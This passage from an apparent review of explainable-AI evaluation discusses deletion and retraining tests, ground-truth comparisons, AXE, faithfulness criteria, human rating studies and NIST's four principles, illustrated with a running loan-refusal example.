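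The choice of baseline also matters with real networks. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy methods, using 2,000 images from each of two datasets. For the metrics that delete or add pixels, they compared the results from black, white, random and uniform baselines. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For pixel flipping, another name for deletion, τ was below 0.2 for some pairs of baselines. Without ties, two such baselines put a pair of methods in the same order less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several baselines.

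A deeper problem is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a network's confidence that a photo shows a goldfish falls after the tester blacks out part of it, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network relied on or the black patches themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues recognised this risk, noting that a model may classify an oval patch revealed on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore start their insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. In the deletion test they use constant colours instead, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

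*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one very different from it. This is an advantage for the first few steps, but by the end of the deletion test the image is as empty as the one insertion starts from.

One of Stassin and colleagues' dummy methods was random noise, which contains no information about the model, yet pixel flipping ranked it well on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. This is probably because black dots scattered over a whole picture disturb the network no matter what they cover. Cai and colleagues also cite Wang and Wang, who showed that one can search directly for the order of deletions that changes the output most. Such an order would get an excellent score even though it was not meant to describe how the model works.

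### Removing features and retraining

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester generates an explanation for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Retraining prevents errors that would occur only because the model wasn't trained on images with gaps. If accuracy still falls a lot, the explanations must have identified useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

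Cai and colleagues argue that this result reflects the design of the test more than the quality of the methods. A new model can perform well only if the altered images still contain useful information, so ROAR tests whether an explanation identifies everything useful for the task. But an attribution is supposed to show only what the original model used.

For example, suppose nearly all applicants with a favoured postcode have a long account history, and hardly anyone else does. A correct attribution ranks the postcode first, so the tester removes it. The model retrained without the postcode relies on account history instead and loses almost no accuracy. ROAR would give the attribution a bad score, although the original model never gave more than 1 point for account history.

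Cai and colleagues identify another distortion, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes features from the highest number down, so those with negative numbers remain. These features can still be informative about the right answer. A feature can even support the right answer and have a negative number, because it supports another answer more. Image classifiers usually compute a score for each possible answer and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the score for every other answer by 2 makes "kite" less probable. When the stronger evidence for "kite" is gone, a retrained model can learn to use the remaining features.

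Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain the model. Higher accuracy now indicates a better explanation, and it doesn't matter whether other useful features exist. In a faster version, KAFT-C, the tester adjusts only the network's last layer, which makes the final classification, so most of the model under test stays unchanged. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the training rounds, KAFT-C was about 100 times faster than retraining from scratch.

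Cai and colleagues compared three attribution methods on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the features. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random. When the researchers kept the highest-ranked features instead, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, always came first. Cai and colleagues count this as evidence for their tests because Integrated Gradients should win in theory.

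That is rather weak evidence, since a test biased towards Integrated Gradients would give the same result. The researchers also filled in the removed features with the method's own baseline, which may have favoured it.

A later result is more persuasive because it went against the prediction. The researchers measured the gap between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-ranked features and one for removing them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the gap for Integrated Gradients was 21.5 with one network but only 3.3 with another, where the method did barely better than random. One possible cause is that features can cancel each other out. For the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 at the point (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0), yet changing either feature alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise and averaging, which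 mixes many paths, raised the gap to about 30.

### Checking that the explanation depends on the model

A parameter-randomisation check tests only whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer, and generates the explanation again. If the explanation is largely unchanged, it fails the check. The lender's tester could change the points to 4 for income, 2 for history and 1 for postcode. Ben's attribution should then change to 4, 2 and 1. If the software still produces 2, 1 and 4, it fails.

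Stassin and colleagues tried this check on dummy methods that don't use the model: random noise, a filter that finds edges in the image, and a fixed bright spot in the middle. The edge filter and the bright spot scored poorly, as they should, but random noise scored well because it is different every time. Passing the check therefore shows that an explanation changes when the model does, but not that it changes correctly.

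Some explanations are surrogates, simple models that imitate the original model and that people read in its place. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes fidelity as the agreement between the surrogate and the original. A tester can measure it as the share of cases in which both give the same output.

Suppose the lender's surrogate is the rule "approve anyone with a favoured postcode". Three features that are each present or absent make eight kinds of applicant, and the rule agrees with the model on seven of them. The exception is someone with only the postcode, who scores 4. If 30% of real applicants are of this kind, the rule agrees with the model on only 70% of real applicants, so a tester has to say which applicants the agreement figure covers.

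A surrogate can match every decision the original model makes and still use different criteria. Suppose the model approves only applicants from certain postcodes, and those applicants all have long account histories while nobody else does. The rule "approve anyone with a long account history" would match the model's decision for every real applicant but give the wrong explanation for the approvals.

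### Comparing with a known answer

If the tester knows how the model works, the most direct test is to compare the explanation with the truth. One simple measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *n* features that the explanation and the truth have in common. For Ben, the score sheet ranks postcode first, income second and history third. A scores 1 for every *n*. B scores 0 for *n* = 1, 0.5 for *n* = 2 and 1 for *n* = 3. Any explanation would score 1 for *n* = 3, because there are only three features.

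Large neural networks have no known correct explanation to check against, so researchers often compare saliency maps with areas that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel is inside a box that someone drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues reported results for this test but also explained why it doesn't measure explanation accuracy. A model may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. An accurate map would then highlight the road, and its brightest pixel could fall outside the box around the car.

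Rawal and colleagues extend this objection to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. One lender's model might use postcodes and another's account histories, yet both might approve almost the same people. If a test has one fixed right answer for each applicant, the same explanation scores best for both models, and the test doesn't show how they differ.

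They make the same objection when the right answer comes from the model's own weights. For example, one simple model with two features might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another might have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Under measures that compare only the order and signs of the features, the same explanations score well for both models. This happens because those measures ignore the sizes of the weights. A measure that compared the numbers, as infidelity does, could distinguish the models. The case against ground truth is therefore much stronger for boxes drawn by people than for weights read from a model.

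Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that doesn't need ground truth. They want an evaluation to depend on the case and the model that the explanation is about, and to ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. For each case, AXE takes the *n* features with the largest numbers in the explanation, ignoring sign. It then finds the *k* cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the original case. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

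Suppose that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, *n* is 1 and AXE uses everyone who matches Ben on the chosen feature. A's top feature is the postcode. The model approves three of the four kinds of applicant with a favoured postcode, so AXE correctly predicts that the model approves Ben. B's top feature is account history. The model approves two of the four kinds with a long history, so AXE's prediction is no better than chance.

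AXE resists a trick called fairwashing because it uses only real cases. A company can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations from LIME and SHAP will then not show the discrimination, and neither will tests that use similar inputs. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this manipulation every time.

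However, AXE uses only the model's outputs for the dataset. If postcode and account history always went together, an explanation naming either would get the same score. AXE would also give an explanation the same score for two models with identical outputs on the dataset, even if they worked differently, which fits poorly with the aim of revealing such differences. A lender could therefore still blame a harmless feature that predicted the decisions as well as the real reason did.

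### Stability and size

Some formal criteria measure properties that people may want in an explanation but that don't make it accurate. Stability is one of them. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation for any input *y* within a distance *r* of the original:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖

Lower values mean more stable explanations. Yeh and colleagues point out that the explanation with the best possible score is one that never changes and is therefore useless. In Stassin and colleagues' experiment, the fixed bright spot scored best on two of the three stability measures.

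Instability can still be a sign of inaccuracy, because some of it comes from the explanation method rather than the model. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging explanations over similar inputs reduced both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases. It therefore makes sense to check stability alongside accuracy, but not as a substitute for it.

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combines stability and size with a comparison of models. He argues that user studies can suffer from confirmation bias, especially when people evaluate explanations that don't match the system's real logic. He proposes four measures that don't depend on people's reactions:

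| Measure | What it compares or counts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| D | The performance of the opaque model and of the best transparent one | With accuracies of 99.5% and 95.5%, D is 0.04 |
| R | Rules in the explanation | With a penalty of 0.005 for each rule after the first, five rules cost 0.02 |
| F | Features used to build the explanation | The same kind of penalty, perhaps only above about seven features |
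| S | The similarity of explanations after small changes to the data | The penalty is a chosen weight times (1 − similarity) |

A false explanation can score well on R, F and S. If the lender told every refused applicant that their account history was too short, the explanation would have one rule and one feature and would never change. It would get no penalty on any of the three, although it was wrong about Ana.

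D involves the model, but it compares how often two models are right, not how often they agree. If each model is right about 95 applicants out of 100, D is zero, but they can still disagree about as many as 10. Two models with a D of zero are therefore not necessarily equivalent, though Rosenfeld treats them as if they were. The difference matters in his own example of a cancer-detection system, which misses different cancers than the radiologists do. Rosenfeld introduces D to judge whether an opaque model performs well enough to justify giving up a transparent one, and it is better suited to that question.

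### When accuracy criteria disagree

Suppose an explanation gives Ben's postcode as the reason a model approved him. It passes a deletion test, because the model refuses him without the postcode. But it fails if the tester keeps the postcode and removes everything else, because the model refuses him again. Both results are correct. The postcode was necessary for the approval but not sufficient, and the explanation doesn't make clear which of the two "reason" means.

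Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement among accuracy criteria has this cause. They describe the criteria with a single formula, the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* is the input and *s* is the model's score for the output that needs explaining. The formula has three components:

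- The comparisons, ν, determine which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
- The assessments, ℓ, determine what counts as a good result in each comparison.
- The aggregation, 𝒜, combines these results into one number, usually by averaging them.

For infidelity, the comparisons are randomly changed inputs, the assessment is the negative squared error, and the aggregation is an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria this way. Some require the attributions to match changes in the score, some require the score to change when the tester disturbs the important features, and others require the score to stay high when only those features remain. ROAR doesn't fit the formula because it changes the model as well as the input.

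They also construct a model with four features and a score of 20 for which three common criteria each choose a different winner:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

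The features in this model interact, so the effect of one depends on which others are present. The lender's model, by contrast, adds up points, so keeping the top features and removing them would always rank the same set of features best for explaining its scores. The two tests could still give different results for its decisions, as they did for Ben.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that better measurement alone can't settle such disagreements, because people first have to decide what readers should learn about the model from an explanation. This seems right for the three criteria in the table, but when pixel flipping ranks random noise above real methods, the measurement is more likely at fault. Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that consistently put all three dummy methods at the bottom.

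According to Shanklin and colleagues, one can choose a criterion by considering the kind of explanation, what it explains, the rules that apply to it, and the purposes it serves. They test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by taking the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, dividing it among the factors with a method related to SHAP, and listing the factors with the largest shares.

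Three considerations favour choosing a reference profile close to the pass mark. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One example in the official guidance uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help people see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the 75th percentile for each factor. Ana, for example, falls short on both postcode and history compared with an applicant who has all 7 points, but only on postcode compared with one who passed with 6 points from income and postcode.

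The law is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

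Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such cases, and they leave the choice of assessments and aggregation for later work. A lender that uses this procedure can therefore defend its reference profile from the official guidance, but it still has to justify how it divides joint effects.

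## Judging explanations by comparison and by ratings

A lender's refusal letter can state every factor correctly and still be one that applicants can't follow. Researchers study how people perceive an explanation by asking them to compare it with others or to rate it. They also use software to measure how closely it resembles one written by a person. In most of these studies, the judges see the explanation but not how the model works, which limits what they can judge.

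### Choosing between two explanations

In a forced choice between two explanations, each one's score is the share of participants who pick it as better. Suppose the lender shows 100 people two letters telling Ana why she was refused. The first says that her account history is short. The second gives the real reason, which is that she doesn't live in a favoured postcode. Random picks would give each letter about 50 votes, so if 70 people pick the first, it clearly wins even though it doesn't give the real reason.

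This preference might be sensible, since a short account history is a familiar reason to refuse credit, while a postcode sounds like an arbitrary one. But people who choose on these grounds are judging the lender's rule more than the explanation, and they can end up preferring a false explanation to a true one because the rule it describes seems more reasonable. Recruiting more people would not help, because none of them can check the letters against the score sheet.

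Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argue generally for separating the two qualities. If the model is replaced, the same explanation remains as convincing as before, although it may no longer describe how the model works. Replacing the model can also make a false explanation true. If the lender swapped the points given for postcode with those given for account history, the model would still refuse Ana with a score of 2, but a long history would now have brought her to 6. The false letter would have become true, and the 100 people would have no reason to change their votes.

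The result also depends on what participants think "better" means. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises studies that ask which explanation is better without saying what the explanation is for. Researchers can avoid some of this vagueness by naming a quality to compare. In a training exercise for the paper's survey, crowd workers saw two explanations of a film recommendation and chose the one that better showed a given quality, such as including only necessary information. Even then, a forced choice doesn't show whether the chosen explanation is good or how much better people thought it was.

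### Ranking several explanations

Participants can rank three or more explanations, usually once for each criterion. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. Three PhD students read 40 claims, each with a verdict and three explanations, one written by people and two generated by models. They ranked the explanations by coverage, meaning whether each one contains the important information and misses nothing that contributes to the fact-check. Explanations that seemed equally good could share a rank, as in "1, 2, 1".

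Researchers usually turn rankings into scores by averaging each explanation's ranks or by counting how often it comes first. The two methods can pick different winners. Suppose ten people rank three letters to Ana, each with a different explanation: her account history, her postcode or the whole score sheet. Five people rank them history, postcode, score sheet; four rank them postcode, score sheet, history; and one ranks them score sheet, postcode, history. The history letter has the most first places, with five, but the postcode letter has the best average rank, at 1.6, compared with 2.0 for history and 2.4 for the score sheet.

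Loakman and Lin used average ranks and found the same order as the original study:

| Explanation | Average rank, original study | Average rank, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Model trained to explain and predict the verdict together | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.89 | 2.03 |

All three averages were worse in the repeat. The difference must come from how the two groups of raters used ties, because without ties the three ranks for a claim always average 2. It isn't evidence that the new raters thought less of the explanations. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.26 in the original study and 0.35 in the repeat. One of the three students ranked a model's explanations above the human ones on average.

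Small ranking panels are still in use. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) first reported the 12-person panel from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the paper. Each explanation covered why a language model was unsure about a claim. For each of the 40 claims, one explanation came from an ordinary prompt and two came from variants of a new method, CLUE, which first finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict. Participants ranked the explanations on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality, and their agreement was again moderate to low.

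According to the paper, participants ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as those from the ordinary prompt. The two shares add up to about 100%, so CLUE's share seems to combine both of its variants. Since these supplied two of the three explanations in every ranking, CLUE would come first about 67% of the time by chance. Its actual share was 68% for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for non-redundancy. The first-place shares are therefore weak evidence of better overall quality, although the average ranks do favour both variants over the ordinary prompt.

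The panel also ranked one variant slightly below the other in overall quality, even though that variant scored higher on an automatic test of accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that this variant kept more strictly to the extracted passages, some of which were fragments that made the text less natural. If so, the rankings partly reflected how well the explanations read.

### Satisfaction and causability scales

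Participants can rate a single explanation without comparing it with anything. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) separates two such judgments, goodness and satisfaction. Independent researchers, who must not have built the system, assess goodness with a checklist before anyone uses the explanation. Users report their satisfaction afterwards, which the paper defines as how far they "feel that they understand" the system or process. Ana could feel that she fully understood her refusal after reading the false letter.

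Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire about how useful explanations are and how well they help people understand causes. They adapted it from the System Usability Scale, a common questionnaire about software from 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As an illustration, a hospital doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. Five of the statements and the doctor's ratings were:

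| Statement | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| I understood the explanations within the context of my work. | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail on demand. | 5 |
| I found the explanations helped me to understand causality. | 5 |
| I did not find inconsistencies between explanations. | 5 |
| I think that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. | 3 |

The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. The doctor's ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and ten neutral ratings give 0.6.

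The wording may also inflate scores. Agreement always counts in the explanation's favour, so a person who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire says would give a score of 0.8. The older usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, which largely cancels the effect of this habit. Holzinger and colleagues also point out that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which would make adding up the ratings questionable.

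It is also unclear what counts as a good score. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which used the causability scale with experts and lay people, treats 0.68 as average. But in Holzinger and colleagues' paper, 68 is the average for the usability scale, which has different questions and runs from 0 to 100. The same level of agreement on the causability scale would give about 0.74. More broadly, *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* found no accepted threshold for any of its criteria.

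People who rate an explanation on several qualities may not judge each one separately. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactuals in 30 scenarios on qualities including feasibility, completeness, trust and fairness. Scenarios that scored well on one quality usually scored well on most others. Good counterfactuals may be good in many ways, or people may form one general impression and repeat it in every answer. A high rating for completeness is therefore weak evidence that the explanation leaves nothing out.

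### Similarity to human explanations

Some researchers collect explanations from people once and then use software to score new ones by their similarity to these references. For written explanations, the software can count shared words, but this can go badly wrong when the meaning depends on a single word. "We refused your application because of your account history" and "We refused your application because of your postcode" share most of their words but give different reasons.

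When an explanation is a selection of sentences, the usual score is F1. It combines precision P, the share of selected sentences that people also marked, with recall R, the share of marked sentences that the system selected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Schuff and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a public test in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and cite supporting sentences. The question is how large the desert around the town of Ghanzi is. People marked two supporting sentences, one saying that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. The system answered correctly but cited the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. The precision and recall of its citations are both 1/2, so their F1 is 1/2.

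A high score shows that the system cites the sentences people would cite, which is evidence of plausibility. It doesn't show that the system used those sentences to make its decision, just as a box drawn around a car doesn't show which part of the image a classifier used.

Schuff and colleagues also tested whether such scores match what readers think. They took ten systems from HotpotQA's public leaderboard and built five artificial ones from correct or random answers and sentences. They assigned five crowd workers to each system, 75 in total, and each worker rated 25 answers. They rated statements such as "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" from 1 to 7, and then rated the whole system for usability and mental effort.

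Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5 on Kendall's τ. The leaderboard ranked systems by joint F1, which combines the scores for the answer and the cited sentences. This score correlated moderately with how well readers thought the explanation showed the system's reasoning. Earlier studies of written explanations had found similarly weak correlations. In two that Schuff and colleagues cite, the best automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.29 and 0.39 on average.

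The systems are now outdated, but the artificial ones still show why a single score misleads. One gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences, and its joint F1 was 0.02. Readers rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct, but 2.1 for helping them understand how the system had reached it. The right sentences can show that an answer is wrong without explaining how the system produced it. Another artificial system gave correct answers but cited every available sentence, about 41 per question. Its joint F1 was 0.12, and its usability rating was 86 out of 100. A system that cited exactly the marked sentences had a joint F1 of 1.00 but a usability rating of 83.

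The ranking of real systems also depended on the measure. S2G-large came fourth of the ten on joint F1 and third on usability, but last on a score for whether its answers appeared in the sentences it cited. A different five people rated each system, so small differences in usability mean little. The choice of raters doesn't affect the disagreement between the two automatic scores.

Schuff and colleagues also found that joint F1 correlated less well with human ratings among later systems, and in some periods negatively. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people aim for it. This is a reasonable explanation, but they calculated each correlation over a 12-month period, which included only a few of the ten systems submitted over about three years.

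Schuff and colleagues propose sorting systems into groups instead of giving each a single score. A system belongs in the first group if no other system is better on one measure and at least as good on all the rest. This avoids having to decide how much each measure should count, but it can admit too many systems. With six human measures, eight of the 15 systems were in the first group, including the one with random answers and correct sentences, which qualified because no other system took readers both less time and less effort. They acknowledge that the method separates systems poorly when there are many measures and few systems.

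### How the purpose changes what people value

Anyone who wants to weight the criteria has to know what the explanation is for. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with financial investments to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 criteria were for different purposes. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan decisions, while the crowd workers considered an investment adviser. The experts' priorities varied significantly with the purpose, but not with the application.

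The combined averages for three criteria and three purposes were:

| | Learning what the AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the AI | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

An auditor checking whether the lender discriminates by postcode needs an accurate and complete explanation and can take time to understand it. A new credit officer who is getting to know the model may prefer a simpler one. One expert said that leaving out some details could help beginners.

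The experts and crowd workers disagreed most clearly about personalisation, meaning explanations tailored to the reader's needs and preferences. Across all purposes, the crowd workers rated it 3.88 on average and the experts rated it 3.14. Designers who ask only other researchers could therefore underestimate it.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the importance ratings as weights, so that an explanation method gets a separate total score for each purpose. This is better than one total for all purposes, although a high score for clarity could still offset a low one for faithfulness. The weights are also uncertain, because participants imagined using explanations but didn't see or rate any for these purposes, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's stated opinions may not match their behavior.

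Faithfulness had the highest average importance of the 12 criteria, at 4.31. People therefore care most about a quality they usually can't judge by reading an explanation. If they prefer the false letter to Ana, it may be because they assume both letters are true.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are cheap to collect. Loakman and Lin paid each of their three raters £15 for about an hour and a quarter of work, or £45 in total. A lender could test a dozen drafts of a letter this way before running a trial with credit officers, and readers would quickly point out confusing sentences or unfamiliar terms. Their comments can also reveal problems with the study itself. One participant in Schuff and colleagues' study reported marking every answer as incorrect unless the system proved it, which the researchers could not have learned from the numbers alone.

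Ratings also help predict whether people will use an explanation. Schuff and colleagues argue that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would benefit them. A decision task may not reveal this problem if participants have to read everything on the screen, whereas a credit officer at work can close the window. But high ratings don't guarantee better performance. Shymanski and colleagues found that participants were equally satisfied with an assistant whether its explanations were informative or empty.

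Ratings are useful when people's reactions are part of the goal. A refusal letter should tell Ana why the model refused her, but it should also be courteous, and the best way to find out whether applicants feel respected is to ask them. Ratings should not decide which reason the letter gives, though. The lender can first use the score sheet to discard every draft that gives a false reason, then ask applicants to choose among the rest.

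## Accuracy and meaningfulness in Phillips et al.

Phillips and colleagues' NIST report treats accuracy and meaningfulness as separate principles and adds two more. We can test whether a refusal letter is accurate by checking it against the score sheet, and whether it is meaningful by asking applicants about it to see if they can follow it.

### How NIST arrived at the principles

Phillips and Przybocki (2020) presented an early version of the principles in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*. They considered cases such as a forensic examiner who has to tell a court how face-recognition software contributed to a conclusion. Their four principles were Explanation, Interpretable, Explanation Accuracy and Knowledge Limits. An explanation was interpretable if users understood it and it allowed them to complete their tasks, so the Interpretable principle originally included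 people's performance.

In August 2020 a larger group published a version for AI systems in general, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). They renamed the second principle Meaningful but still referred to an explanation's usefulness for a task. NIST invited comments until 15 October and held a public workshop. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists 54 entries from companies, trade associations, researchers and private individuals. NIST published the final report in September 2021 as NIST Interagency or Internal Report 8312. Its definition of the Meaningful principle no longer mentions tasks.

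### The four principles

Phillips and colleagues define the principles as follows:

| Principle | Definition in the final report |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives or contains "accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for its outputs, its processes or both |
| Meaningful | Its explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation Accuracy | Each explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", gives a true account of the system's process, or does both |
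| Knowledge Limits | The system runs only in the conditions that its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output |

The first principle sets no standard of quality. The lender would satisfy it by printing "Reason code 2" on every refusal, even if the code was wrong or nobody knew what it meant. Phillips and colleagues treat having an explanation as a precondition for the other three principles, which describe properties the explanation should have. The Meaningful principle sets a standard that depends on the reader, and Explanation Accuracy sets one that depends on the system.

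Knowledge Limits fits this scheme less well. Phillips and colleagues give the example of software that identifies bird species. It should report that it found no bird if someone submits a photo of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species if the photo shows a blurred bird. In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) objected that this is a rule about when a system should run, not a property of an explanation. He also doubted that every system could follow it. Software trained only to sort birds into species has no category for "not a bird", so it will assign the apple to a bird species. His first objection seems right, although a message such as "I found no bird" also explains why the software gave no species. Phillips and colleagues found little research on evaluating this principle and left it out of their review of measures.

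The definitions changed between the draft and the final report. The draft, partly reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020), required explanations to be understandable to "individual users". The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, asked whether this meant each doctor or doctors as a group, and Hadjimichael suggested "intended users". The final wording is close to his, so the lender can write one kind of letter for refused applicants and another for auditors without testing every letter on its recipient.

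The draft definition of Explanation Accuracy required an explanation to reflect the system's process for generating the output. Ana's counterfactual about her postcode arguably failed this requirement, because it doesn't describe how the model adds up points. The final definition also accepts an explanation that correctly gives the reason for the output, so a counterfactual like hers can pass.

This helps with a puzzling sentence in the final report, in which Phillips and colleagues write that Wachter and colleagues "argue that explanations do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". Hadjimichael had said that the sentence was missing a "not" in the draft, but the final version doesn't have one either. He was probably right, because the next sentences describe counterfactuals as sufficient and note that they need not reveal a system's inner workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations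 Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that a counterfactual can help someone understand, contest or change a decision without a description of the model's internal logic.

Even with "not" added, the sentence would still be misleading under the final definition. A counterfactual must be true of the model, even though it doesn't have to describe the process. If the lender told Ana that a long account history would have won her the loan, that would be a false counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues' argument doesn't justify.

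### Why an understandable explanation can still be inaccurate

Phillips and Przybocki illustrate the difference with a system that correctly identifies an object on the road as a car. An explanation that the object has two legs and three wings is obviously wrong. An explanation that it is the right size and has four wheels sounds sensible, but if the system relied on the object's resemblance to a particular car in its training data, this explanation is also wrong, and readers would not notice.

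Accuracy and meaningfulness are easy to confuse. Phillips and Przybocki describe a system that writes explanations for its identifications of birds, and they say its developers measured the accuracy of the explanations by having birders judge them. Birders can tell whether the bird in a photo has a red crest, but not whether the network used the crest to identify it. Phillips and Przybocki acknowledge later in the passage that the research they discuss had not addressed whether explanations reflect a network's decision process.

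Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. If Ana would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but the score sheet still correctly explains how the model made it. If she would have defaulted, the refusal was right, but the letter citing her account history still gives the wrong reason.

The Center for Data Innovation called NIST's account of this distinction "overly simplistic". It cited a 2019 experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which 327 participants saw systems for detecting offensive tweets. People generally trusted a system more when its decisions were more accurate. Adding an explanation to a highly accurate system lowered trust, whether or not the explanation was accurate. For a moderately accurate system, an accurate explanation made no difference and a less accurate one lowered trust. The Center concluded that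 decision accuracy can matter more for trust than explanation accuracy. That may be true, but it isn't an objection to separating the two, since the experiment could compare their effects only because the researchers varied them separately.

Explanations differ in their level of detail, which is another reason for a separate accuracy principle. Phillips and colleagues imagine a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding to a colleague in full technical detail, gives an undergraduate only the main points, and explains it very differently to friends and parents. The version for the colleague is the most complete, but the parents might not understand it.

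Their other example is an alert from the US National Weather Service, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" They treat "Take Action" as the alert and "Tornado Warning" as its explanation. By some measures this explanation isn't very accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. But it is short enough for almost anyone to understand and act on quickly. Phillips and colleagues add that more information might help when people have stopped responding to alerts, for instance after too many false alarms.

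In both examples, "accuracy" partly means completeness. The tornado alert leaves things out, but what it includes can be entirely true, whereas the lender's letter about account history is false. A single accuracy score that marked both down for the same amount of missing information would hide this important difference.

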